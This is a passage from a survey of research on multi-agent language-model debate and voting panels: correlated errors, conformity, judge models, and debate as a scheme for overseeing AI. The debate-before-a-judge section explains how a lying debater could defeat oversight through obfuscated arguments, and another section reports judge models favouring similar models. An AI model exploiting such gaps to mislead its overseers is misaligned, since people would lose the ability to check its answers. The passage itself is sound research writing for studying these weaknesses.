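Even with these assumptions, the proof has two weak steps. First, it shows that a correct answer makes the next round better than it would have been without one, and infers that each round is better than the last. This does not follow, because wrong answers can outweigh the correct one. In the library example, the careful copy starts with odds of 9 to 1 on the right reading, and one answer that doubles those odds and four that halve them leave it at 18 to 16. Second, the proof treats the gap between one model's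 accuracy and the majority's as negligible in large groups, but Condorcet's theorem implies that the gap can be large. If nine independent voters are each right 70 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 90 per cent of the time, so debate would have to add 20 points to a model's accuracy just to equal the vote.

Experimental results are also mixed. Hu and colleagues had seven copies of a model debate for up to ten rounds, using Gemini 2.0 Flash and small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Debate scored higher than voting in 15 of 22 pairings of model and test, lower in six, and the same in one. Many of the differences were within the margin of error. On JudgeBench, which tests how well models judge other models' answers, the seven copies tended to end up either all right or all wrong, often within two rounds.

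That pattern also shows how little we can learn from an unchanged average. Suppose the copies start out 60 per cent accurate, and 60 groups in 100 end up unanimously right and 40 unanimously wrong. Average accuracy is still 60 per cent, but every group now agrees, so agreement no longer helps anyone tell the right groups from the wrong ones.

| | What a model learns from another's answer | Does a right answer have more pull than a wrong one? | Result |
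|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | One more count for that answer | No | Expected belief stays the same |
| Estornell and Liu | A clue to what the question means | Not if the models share a misconception | The majority's reading takes over |
| Hu and colleagues | A clue to what the question means | Yes, by assumption | Accuracy rises if one answer starts out right |

Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, treat the first and last rows as situations that both occur, one neutral and one corrective, and try to use debate only in the corrective one. In their system, a lead model answers alone unless the probabilities behind its answer suggest low confidence, in which case it consults another model. Their guaranteed gain is the share of questions on which the leader has low confidence, times the chance that a consulted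 model has the right idea, times the improvement this brings. With made-up values of 20 per cent, 50 per cent and 30 points, the gain is three points. This is a sensible way to save computation, but it can't correct the leader's confident errors because the system doesn't consult another model when the leader's confidence is high.

These schemes also cannot supply facts that no member has, such as those in the library's June report. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) studies three GPT-5.5 Chat agents that check claims against fixed documents. It points out that discussion among agents with the same evidence cannot reveal a source none of them received.

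### A theory borrowed from magnets

*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) applies the equations for how atoms line up in a magnet to language models that choose between two options. Each atom acts like a small compass needle that tends to line up with its neighbours. An outside field pulls all the needles one way, while heat turns them at random. Below a critical temperature, the needles line up even if the field is very weak.

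The needles' pull on one another becomes *conformity*, λ, which is how strongly a model follows the others. The outside field becomes the model's own leaning, h, which combines any pull towards the correct answer with any bias. Heat becomes the *sampling temperature*, T, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Let m be the group's average choice, from −1 if all choose one option to +1 if all choose the other, and let z be the number of other models that each one reads. Leaving out a random term that matters in small groups, the next round's average is

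tanh((λz · m + h) / T)

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between −1 and 1. The group locks in when λz/T is greater than about 1, and a small leaning is then enough to decide which side wins. If the models have no leaning but happen to split 55 to 45, m is 0.1. With λz/T at 2, that split grows to about 97 to 3 in five rounds. With λz/T at 0.5, it is almost even again after three. In the analysis by Choi and colleagues, a lead stays the same on average because a model gives each answer in proportion to how many models hold it. Here, a strongly conformist model responds more than proportionally, so small leads grow.

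In groups of three to ten models, the change is gradual rather than sudden. The theory suggests that raising the temperature, using less conformist models, or having each model read fewer others should prevent lock-in. But the temperature T divides the whole expression, so raising it weakens the pull of the correct answer as well as the pull of the bias.

Okawa tested the theory on 11 models, including versions of GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek V3. The models chose between the letters O and I in one task and assigned jobs to a woman's or a man's name in another. Neither task has a right answer, so any strong consensus counted as bias. Okawa controlled the bias by raising the score the model gave to one option, and the noise by changing the temperature. As predicted, weak biases turned into near-unanimity at low temperatures but mostly did not at high ones.

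This is less conclusive than it looks, because at low temperature each copy gives its preferred answer nearly every time, so copies agree even without any discussion. Okawa estimated that the GPT models had negative conformity on the names task, meaning that they leaned away from the others' choices, yet GPT-4.1 Nano still came close to unanimity on it at low temperatures. Okawa also saw consensus grow from round to round in several models, which is better evidence of conformity.

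A test with mixed groups is more convincing. Okawa estimated conformity and leaning from groups of three identical models, then used the estimates to predict what a group of GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek would do. The predictions closely matched the results. As the bias varied, the mixed group's average choice ranged from −0.5 to 0.2, compared with −0.7 to 0.5 for the identical groups. Mixing therefore weakened the consensus but did not remove it.

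Okawa also tried two practical tasks, in which ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano picked investments and six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged pairs of answers, one from each of those two models. At temperatures below about 0.5, the investors quickly agreed on portfolios heavy in American shares, and the judges quickly agreed to favour their own model's answers. Returns were also worse, and the judges agreed less with human judges. Giving the copies different temperatures reduced the bias and improved the results. However, the theory reduces each response to a choice between options, so it can't distinguish a group that conforms from one persuaded by a good argument.

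### Debate before a judge

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue before a judge. Their central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A false answer must rest on a false step somewhere, and the opponent can point to it. The judge then has to examine only that step, much as someone can follow one line of play in a chess game without studying every possible game.

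Complexity theory classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge with limited time who reads one argument can settle the questions in a class called NP, where a short proof can confirm a "yes" answer. With two debaters, the same judge can settle every question in PSPACE, a class that most researchers believe is far larger. This result assumes that both debaters argue perfectly and that the judge can correctly decide the last small point in dispute.

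Perfect play is hard to achieve. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the problem of *obfuscated arguments*, long arguments that contain a flaw neither side can locate. Suppose one debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, and divides the claim into many smaller ones, each stating that no factor lies in a certain range. The opponent has run a quick test that shows the number is not prime but does not reveal its factors, so it knows that one of the smaller claims is false, but not which. If it challenges one at random, the judge will almost certainly find that claim to be true. In this case the opponent could win by explaining the quick test instead, but many questions have no such shortcut. The judge can't reject all long arguments either, since a sound one may look the same.

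*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, 2025) offers a partial solution. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, only has to state how probable each smaller claim is, rather than find the flaw. The prover then picks one estimate and argues that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If a flaw lies in one of 100 steps and nobody knows which, the estimator can give each step 99 per cent. The prover then has no estimate it can challenge effectively, and the estimator can still reject the whole argument without contradicting its estimates, because one false step invalidates the argument.

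But 100 sound steps might get the same estimates, each only one point too low and so hardly worth challenging. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore have to assume stability, which roughly means that an honest prover can find an argument whose conclusion does not depend on such small errors. Under that assumption, they prove that an honest debater can win using about as much computation as its opponent. Nobody yet knows how many real questions have stable arguments.

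None of these guarantees covers ordinary discussion among models. The proofs assume opponents who play the game well and gain only when the other side loses, whereas copies in a multi-agent debate are told to consider one another's answers and lose nothing by giving in. In the version that Hu and colleagues study, the debate stops as soon as everyone agrees, so a wrong consensus in the first round ends it before anyone has argued. The debaters also decide the final answer themselves, by agreement or by vote. Adding a judge model restores one part of the original design, but the proofs also assume that the judge gets the last small point right. If that point is whether two monthly totals count the same things, a judge model that reads only the debate cannot find out.

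## How often models make the same mistakes

Researchers get the numbers for the panel formulas by giving many real models the same questions and comparing their answers. No model sees another's answer, so any overlap in their mistakes must come from the models, the questions or the answer key, but it is hard to tell which.

### The same wrong answer from different models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. Overall agreement would reveal little, because good models agree mostly when both are right. The study used stored answers from two public leaderboards, HELM and Hugging Face, which use versions of the multiple-choice test MMLU. HELM's questions have four options, and most of Hugging Face's have ten.

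| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong option, average pair | 60% | 42.3% |
| Same wrong option if models chose among them at random | 33.3% | 12.7% |
| Pairs above the random level | 97.5% | 100% |

Random choice is a low baseline because exam writers pick wrong options that tempt people. Even two students who had never met would probably share wrong answers more often than chance. The figures show that models make the same mistakes, but not how much of this comes from similar training.

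Some of the agreement between models probably comes from shared architectures and developers. In the Hugging Face data, two models with the same basic architecture chose the same wrong option about 8 percentage points more often than other pairs, and two models from the same company did so about 7 points more often. But models from different companies can also agree on wrong answers. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the HELM questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

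More accurate models also made more similar mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies choose the same wrong option on about 60 per cent of the HELM questions they both get wrong. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is about 74 per cent. Strong models may be converging, or they may get different questions wrong than weak models do. Weak models often fail by guessing, which spreads their errors across the wrong options, while strong models may fail mostly where one wrong option is very tempting or the answer key is wrong.

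Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure called CAPA. It compares the rate at which two models choose the same option, A, with the rate for two unrelated models of the same accuracy that spread their errors evenly over the wrong options, E:

(A − E) / (1 − E)

Suppose two models each answer 60 per cent of four-option questions correctly. If their answers were independent, they would agree on 0.6² + 0.4²/3, or 41 per cent, of the questions. If they actually agree on 70 per cent, their CAPA is (0.70 − 0.41)/(1 − 0.41), or about 0.49. A CAPA of zero means that two models agree no more often than chance. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity was higher in the more accurate groups.

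Goel and colleagues also tested whether judge models favour models similar to themselves. Nine judges marked written answers from 39 models without an answer key, and all nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. This held after the researchers allowed for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 per cent of the answers from the small Qwen2.5-7B but only 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51 per cent against 41). Using a different model as the judge therefore does not remove the bias if the two models make similar mistakes.

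Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions. Measured against human ratings, the errors of two models from different companies had an average correlation of about 0.65. This figure is probably too high, because any quirk in a human rating shifts both models' errors in the same direction. In a simulation where 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 per cent if the rankings were random. Some of the applicants rejected everywhere may simply have been unsuitable.

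### What a panel's agreement is worth

Kohli's panel of nine judge models was worth only 2.18 effective votes because the models' mistakes overlapped. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common label as correct.

The panel was right on 72.0 per cent of the pairs and its best member on 71.8 per cent. On two related datasets and a test of choosing the better of two answers, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points, although a user without an answer key would not know which member was best. Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature barely changed the effective number of votes. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered that number slightly, to 1.94.

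All nine models gave the same label to 319 pairs, and they were right on 290 of these, or 90.9 per cent. About one unanimous verdict in eleven was wrong, close to the one in twelve for the made-up panel in the section on probability. Kohli estimates that the rate would have been about one in 5,000 if the errors had been independent. Unanimity was still a useful sign, since the panel was right on only 63.1 per cent of the pairs its members disagreed on.

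People appear to do much better. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth 5.8 votes on the same sentence pairs, and 4.8 and 4.0 on the two related datasets. But this comparison is unfair to the models, because the correct label is by definition the one that most people chose, so a large group of annotators can't be wrong together. If the models all use the word "contradiction" a little more broadly than the annotators do, that counts as a shared error, and about half of the mistakes on pairs that every model got wrong were incorrect answers of "contradiction". Kohli also drew the ten labels at random from the hundred collected for each pair, which hides any habits that particular annotators share.

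Chen measured the all-wrong rate in a larger and newer pool of models, ranging from small open models to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The pool included 67 models for the mathematics tests, 18 for programming and 52 for the multiple-choice version of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Test | Questions every model got wrong | All-wrong rate | 95% confidence interval |
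|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 3.0–8.1% |
| MATH-Hard | 13 of 298 | 4.4% | 2.3–7.3% |
| Competitive programming | 5 of 63 | 7.9% | 2.6–17.6% |
| GPQA, multiple choice | 0 of 130 | 0% | 0–3% |
| GPQA, written answers | 10 of 79 | 12.7% | 6.2–22.0% |

The two GPQA rows draw their questions from the same source, and Chen found the same contrast on the 79 questions that appeared in both forms. On a multiple-choice question, at least one of dozens of models will nearly always pick the right letter by luck, so a low all-wrong rate on a multiple-choice test is poor evidence that some model knows the answer.

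The other rates may be somewhat too high. The best model in Chen's pool scored only 83.6 per cent on MATH-500, whereas DeepSeek had reported 97.3 per cent for its R1 model in January 2025. Chen's marking program may have rejected some correct answers because it could not match them to the answer key. Five judge models marked the written GPQA answers, and they could share errors too. Models can also all get a question wrong without agreeing on the same wrong answer. All nine models in Kohli's panel were wrong on 51 pairs, but they chose the same wrong label on only 29 of them.

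### Whether mixing model families helps

Using models from different developers, as is commonly recommended, would have done little to reduce shared errors in Kohli's panel. The average error correlation was about 0.44 for models from the same family and 0.39 for models from different families. Each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different families, and the most similar were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

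Gorbett and colleagues measured false agreement, where two models accept the same false claim, in 15 open models from five families. They compared families using *probes*, small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether a claim is true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced false agreement only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent of false claims. With another type, false agreement rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

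The gain is so small because correlation affects only one of the two terms in the formula for false agreement. False agreement ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent across individual pairs, so measuring a particular pair is much better than relying on who made the models. Gorbett and colleagues found more false agreement when they read the models' text answers instead of their internal activity. The rate was 30.2 per cent, and still 13.3 per cent after they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes.

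Combining different models can help when they are about equally accurate. Chen combined three models from a group with similar accuracy and compared the result with three samples from the best model. The mixed group was 2.7 points more accurate on average, and its members' errors had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for repeated samples. Chen also tested every possible group of three from a pool of 15 models of unequal accuracy. Weak models outvoted strong ones, so the majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the group's best member on a hard test and 2 points less accurate on an easier mix.

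### One model asked many times

Voting over samples from a single model can correct only the errors that vary from sample to sample. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer and 15 random samples all contain the same mistake. They counted such errors in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more, so voting can correct a smaller share of their errors.

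Self-consistent errors are also harder to detect with the usual methods. *Semantic entropy* measures how much a model's samples differ in meaning. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.82 and 0.92 at telling right answers from wrong ones when the errors varied, but between 0.36 and 0.54 when they were self-consistent. This drop follows almost from the definition of self-consistent errors, but asking the model whether its own answer was true also worked less well on them.

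Tan and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The 60 per cent that Kim and colleagues report on HELM is not directly comparable, because they counted only questions that both models got wrong. Tan and colleagues counted every question that the Qwen model consistently got wrong, and the much larger Llama model presumably got many of those right. A stronger model can therefore catch most of a weaker model's self-consistent errors, even if the two tend to give the same wrong answer when both fail.

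Wang and colleagues proposed measuring confidence by the share of samples that give the most common answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested how well this share predicts whether the answer is correct. Fifty-three people on a graduate course collected 265,000 answers to questions from GPQA and the AIME mathematics competition, sampling three sizes of GPT-4.1 50 times per question. Answers with more agreement were more often correct for every combination of model, prompt and test, but the rank correlation was only between 0.20 and 0.59.

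The largest model was the most consistent on GPQA, but agreement among its samples was the least reliable sign of a correct answer. At least 80 per cent of its samples agreed in 77 per cent of the results, and 48 per cent of those high-agreement answers were wrong. The share of high-agreement answers that were wrong was 36 per cent for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini in the same comparison, and 28 per cent in separate runs that prompted GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step.

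These models date from 2025. Ding also checked newer ones, but with only ten samples on each of 48 questions. In that check, high-agreement answers were wrong 36 per cent of the time for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Agreement was more useful for saving computation, since a rule that stopped sampling once the answers agreed used 60 per cent fewer samples with no loss of accuracy.

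Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used the same data to study why wrong samples agree. They simulated the samples for each question as independent throws of a loaded die, and estimated how strongly the die favoured each answer from other runs on the same question. On GPQA, the simulation reproduced 81 to 93 per cent of the agreement in runs where the winning answer was wrong. On AIME it reproduced 59 to 78 per cent, and differences between runs, such as each person's choice of prompt, could account for the rest. In new runs with five open models and a fixed procedure, the simulation reproduced practically all of the agreement, so these samples behaved much like the independent draws that Sasahara and colleagues describe.

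### Confidence-weighted and "surprisingly popular" votes

A better rule for combining votes might still find the right answer when a simple count misleads. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested five rules with five open models, from Gemma 3 4B to Qwen3 235B. The rules were a majority vote, the single most confident answer, votes weighted by stated confidence, votes weighted by predicted popularity, and the "surprisingly popular" rule. Each model answered every yes-or-no question 25 times, giving 125 votes per question when all five models were pooled.

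Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed the "surprisingly popular" rule in 2017 for crowds of people. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and the rule picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Suppose 80 per cent of a crowd believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and expect 95 per cent to say so. The other 20 per cent know that it is Harrisburg, but they also know that the mistake is common, so they expect 80 per cent to say Philadelphia. The average prediction for Philadelphia is 92 per cent, but only 80 per cent vote for it, so the rule picks Harrisburg.

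None of the five rules consistently beat a single sample across four tests. On BoolQ, a set of factual questions, majority voting over a model's own samples raised GPT-oss-20B's accuracy from 74 to 80 per cent but left GPT-oss-120B's at 80. The worst results came from 35 yes-or-no questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, where single answers were right only 10 to 28 per cent of the time. This is far below chance, and voting did not fix it. The exam's makers had kept only questions that leading models of the time got wrong, which helps explain the low scores, but other models later gave the same wrong answers.

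On those 35 questions, choosing the opposite of the "surprisingly popular" rule's answer would have been right 80 per cent of the time, but on the other tests reversing the rule did no better than chance. The rule relies on a minority that knows the right answer and expects to be outvoted, and the models rarely included such a minority. They were much better at predicting how other models would vote than at judging whether an answer was true. Weighting by confidence failed because the models' stated confidence rose faster than their accuracy, and was about as closely related to agreement between models as to correctness.

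The study is weaker evidence against voting in general. Three of the tests had only 100 questions each, with margins of error of up to about ten points, so a gain of a few points could easily go unnoticed. One test covered events after the models' training, and if none of the models knew anything useful, no rule could have helped. The results for Com2Sense, a test of common sense, also look odd. Voting lowered the scores of three of the four models tested there by 23 to 24 points each. Drops that large would require close votes on many questions, but changing the temperature changed the winning answer in only 1.5 per cent of cases. The scoring may have been faulty.

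Kohli gave more weight to the more accurate judges, but this raised the panel's score only from 72.0 to 72.2 per cent, even with weights calculated from known answers. Across four datasets, the methods that gave stable results closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

### Are the questions simply hard?

A less worrying explanation for much of this is that some questions are harder than others, so models may fail together on them, like the programs that Eckhardt and Lee modelled. If that is the whole reason, the measured correlations depend more on the exam questions than on the models.

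*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for this view. In stored answers from 395 models to 27,842 questions, the median CAPA was 0.498. Zinner then used an item-response model, a statistical tool from educational testing, to predict how likely each model was to answer each question correctly. The predictions depend on the model's ability, the question's difficulty, and how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Zinner checked whether pairs of models still failed together more often than predicted, and found a median correlation of −0.018, which is close to zero.

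Only about 4 per cent of the possible pairs of models had answered enough of the same questions for this comparison, so Zinner gave ten models 1,500 new questions. After the adjustment, a small dependence of 0.068 remained between models from different families.

Kohli measured difficulty by how much the hundred annotators disagreed, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The panel was 22 points less accurate than independent judges would have been. Sorting the sentence pairs into three levels of difficulty explained 6.8 per cent of this gap, and using ten levels explained 13.5 per cent. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among pairs of similar difficulty, the average correlation between the models' errors fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so shared difficulty of this kind accounts for only a small part of the correlation.

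Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, and concluded that difficulty does not explain why stronger models make more similar mistakes. Zhang and colleagues ran a version of their simulation that kept each question's difficulty but spread the wrong answers evenly, and it reproduced only 34 to 55 per cent of the agreement among wrong samples from GPT-4.1 models.

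| | Measure of difficulty | What difficulty left unexplained | What the method could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zinner | Estimated from the models' own answers | Almost nothing in old data, 0.068 in new data | A myth that fools most models counts as difficulty |
| Kohli | Disagreement among people | 86 to 93% of the accuracy gap on the main dataset | Some questions are easy for people but hard for models |
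| Goel and colleagues | Easier and harder questions compared | Most of the trend towards similar errors | Difficulty may explain overlap at every level of ability |
| Zhang and colleagues | One model's accuracy on each question | 45 to 66% of the agreement among wrong samples | Different models may behave differently from samples of one |

Zinner and Kohli disagree largely because they define difficulty differently. Zinner's adjustment probably attributes too much to difficulty. If most models repeat a myth, a question about it looks hard in Zinner's data, and the adjustment removes the error that a user should worry about. Estimating difficulty from the same answers also pulls the average leftover correlation towards zero, because the estimate is chosen to match how many models got the question right. Kohli's method probably attributes too little to difficulty, because it counts any question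 that people find easy and models tend to get wrong as unexplained, whatever the reason.

The made-up panel of nine models shows how the two results can both be true. An item-response model could rate the panel's misleading questions as very difficult, which would leave no unexplained correlation between the models' errors. But those questions may be difficult because all nine models' answers rely on the same false premise.

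When models don't know an answer and guess at random, their votes almost always split, which a user can see. If nine models guessed among four options, all nine would choose the same wrong option about once in 87,000 questions. Models reach a wrong consensus when something misleads them towards the same answer, and this happens even when the question has no multiple-choice options. On MATH, where models write their own answers, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that when several models erred on a question, they gave the same wrong answer 53 per cent of the time.

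Sometimes the models are right and the answer key is wrong. Bradley's *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 exam questions that all 37 models got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same option, and in six of those seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Looking for near-total agreement against the key may therefore be a good way to find mistakes in a test. But these were only seven of the 160 questions, and Bradley considers the key correct in most cases. Gorbett and colleagues also found an error correlation of 0.28 between models' text answers on a set of simple statements with almost no labelling mistakes.

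Other experiments remove difficulty altogether by giving models no question to answer, and they show that models can still agree. Bradley gave GPT-4o only the answer options, and it strongly preferred some of them. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models agreed well above chance, with a score of up to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The researchers attribute this to similar built-in tendencies. A simpler explanation may be that most such strings contain a capital A, B, C or D, which several models might copy.

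### What the cause changes for someone who relies on the vote

A user who sees only the votes faces the same error rate among unanimous answers on a given set of questions, whether the models err together because the questions are hard or because they have picked up the same habits. Kohli's panel was wrong on 9.1 per cent of its unanimous verdicts on sentence pairs, whatever the cause. Adjusting for difficulty would help this user only if they could recognise the difficult questions before knowing the answers.

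The right remedy for shared errors depends on their cause. Mixing differently trained models can help with errors learned in training, but not with errors caused by a misleading question. In a related test, Zinner gave models strongly conflicting instructions, which made them fail together 4.3 times as often.

How often unanimous verdicts are wrong also depends on the mix of questions. In the made-up panel, one unanimous verdict in twelve is wrong when 20 per cent of the questions are misleading. The rate would be about one in 56 if 5 per cent were misleading, and about one in four if half were. The nine models would be the same in each case, so a panel's error rate on an exam can be a poor guide to how far to trust it on a user's own questions.

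## Experiments in which models see one another's answers

Models nearly always agree more after they read one another's answers and answer again. Researchers can find out where the extra agreement comes from, and whether the answers improve, by recording each model's answer before and after the exchange. The answers usually improve little when all the models have the same information.

### Seven judges and one round of debate

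In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) asked seven models from different providers, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku and Qwen3-max, to judge whether 600 pieces of code written by other models were correct. Shu ran each piece against a full set of tests to determine whether it worked. The judges first voted without seeing one another's verdicts. In each of three further rounds, every judge saw the other six verdicts, with up to 400 characters of reasoning for each, and voted again.

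Shu could follow 291 of the 600 solutions through every round. The judges were unanimous on 39.5 per cent of these in the blind vote, 95.2 per cent after one round of debate and 99.3 per cent after three. The majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8 to 92.4 per cent, a gain of two correct verdicts. In the first round, 96 per cent of the changes in verdict were towards the majority the judge had just seen.

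The rise in unanimity makes the change look bigger than it was for individual judges. Only 11.8 per cent of individual verdicts changed in the first round. A single dissenter among the seven judges prevents unanimity, so about 240 changed verdicts made the panel unanimous on 162 more solutions.

Shu is most concerned that the errors became unanimous. In the blind vote, the majority was wrong on 24 of the 291 solutions, and at least one judge dissented on 16 of those. After the third round, the majority was wrong on 22, all unanimously. But dissent in the blind vote had been only a weak sign of error. The majority was wrong on 9.1 per cent of the 176 solutions that split the judges and 7.0 per cent of the 115 on which they agreed. A narrow vote was a stronger sign. Across all 600 solutions, the majority was right on 65.3 per cent of four-to-three votes and 85.5 per cent of the rest.

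After the debate, 7.6 per cent of the unanimous verdicts were wrong, so unanimity was about as reliable as before. But nearly all the verdicts were now unanimous, so agreement no longer helped to identify which ones to check.

Outside evidence also had less effect after the debate. When Shu replaced one judge's blind vote with the result of running a fifth of the tests, the change corrected the verdicts on two solutions. After a round of debate, the same replacement changed no verdicts. A single vote can overturn only a four-to-three majority, and only two verdicts were still that close.

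### Why the judges converged

To find the cause, Shu repeated the first round of debate under three other conditions. The table covers the 280 solutions that were usable in all of them.

| What the judges saw before voting again | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the original blind vote) | 43.2% |
| A request to take a second careful look, with no other verdicts | 83.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock justifications | 78.2% |
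| The other judges' real verdicts, without reasoning | 89.6% |
| The real verdicts with reasoning (full debate) | 93.9% |

The second look accounts for about 80 per cent of the rise, although no judge learned anything about the others. Persuasion and conformity to the other judges' votes therefore don't explain most of the convergence. Similar models can reach the same choice separately. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents on one model that started work on a game at the same time. Eighteen of them gave their code branch exactly the same name.

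The random verdicts show that the judges do conform. Shu's program drew these verdicts without reference to the code, yet 89.5 per cent of changed verdicts moved towards the majority the judge saw. Some of this would have happened anyway, because most of the code was correct and most of the random verdicts were "correct". The judges changed about as many verdicts in this condition as in the others, which suggests that the displayed verdicts mainly affected the direction of the changes.

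Real verdicts without reasoning accounted for most of the panel's remaining change, and the reasoning added 4.3 points. This is a weak test of the effect of argument, since the reasoning was limited to 400 characters, which leaves little room to explain a bug. In one case, a judge that had correctly found a bug withdrew its objection because most reviewers had approved the code.

These results leave out most of the cases where the judges were closely divided. Shu dropped a solution as soon as any judge gave a reply that could not be read as a verdict, which removed 277 of the 600 in the first round. The panel had split four to three on 31.1 per cent of the dropped solutions, compared with 3.7 per cent of those that remained. The majority had been right on 70.8 per cent of the dropped solutions and 92.0 per cent of the rest. The judges had begun unanimous on only 25.0 per cent of the full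 600, so comparing that figure with the result for the remaining solutions would have exaggerated the effect of debate by about 13 points. Shu avoided this by following the same solutions throughout.

One judge, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was involved in 256 of the 277 losses. Without it, unanimity still rose from 55.4 to 95.3 per cent in one round, but this analysis covers only 298 solutions, seven more than before. The effect of debate on the more disputed half is still unknown. A smaller test on 141 mathematics problems gave a similar result. Unanimity rose from 73.8 to 97.2 per cent, and the number of unanimous errors rose from one to seven.

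### Debate compared with a vote

If debate mostly produces agreement, a vote on the models' first answers should do about as well as debate. Choi and colleagues compared voting and debate on seven tests, using five copies of each model. With Llama-3.1-8B, a single copy averaged 62.0 per cent, the vote 72.4 and the best form of debate 69.9. A version of debate in which a central agent merged the answers scored 60.9 at best, below a single copy.

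The vote also beat debate with Qwen2.5-7B, but nearly all of its lead came from one test, simple arithmetic, where the vote scored 99 per cent and two rounds of debate scored 76. Both averaged about 73 per cent on the other six tests. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, the two methods scored within half a point of each other on school mathematics and on a test of everyday inference. Debate did slightly better on medical questions when the copies played roles such as doctor and psychologist (84.2 per cent against 82.4).

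Debate and voting perform roughly equally well in most of these tests, which still favours voting because it uses less computation. In two rounds of debate, each copy answers three times instead of once and also reads the other answers.

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested debate among models of unequal strength. They formed ten groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and compared the accuracy of each group's vote before debate with that of its vote after two rounds. Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 combinations of group and test. It fell for every group on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, but rose for six groups on school mathematics. The largest drop was on general exam questions, where a group of one Llama and two Mistral models went from 40 to 28 per cent. The largest gain, 5.6 points, was on the same questions, for the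 group with one of each model. Many of the smaller changes are within the margin of error, because each test used samples of 100 questions, repeated five times.

Wynn and colleagues found that models switched from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. This does not by itself show a preference for wrong answers, because the number of switches in each direction also depends on how many answers start out right. Suppose 75 of 100 answers start out right, and debate turns ten of those wrong and corrects eight of the other 25. Accuracy falls by two points, even though a wrong answer was more than twice as likely to change as a right one. Because right answers initially outnumber wrong ones three to one in this example, debate would raise accuracy only if wrong answers were more than three times as likely to change.

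A model was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other model agreed with it. Wynn and colleagues tried to counter this by telling the models they would earn a payoff for each correct answer. This didn't reduce the harmful switches, which in many cases became more frequent.

### Groups that start out wrong or misinformed

The outcome depends heavily on the starting answers. *One Axis, No Brake* (Yibo Hu, July 2026) studied groups of small open models on school science questions and on TruthfulQA. On TruthfulQA, groups that began mostly right reached a correct consensus 71 to 100 per cent of the time, while groups that began mostly wrong did so 0 to 32 per cent of the time. A plain vote on the starting answers would hardly have done better for the groups that began mostly wrong, but it would have shown that some models disagreed.

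Increasing the group from 6 to 24 members made no difference. Mixed groups scored 60 to 66 per cent on TruthfulQA, while their best member scored 71 to 77 per cent. Members who were right but in the minority lost at least 71 per cent of the time, although this figure is based on at most 21 questions per run.

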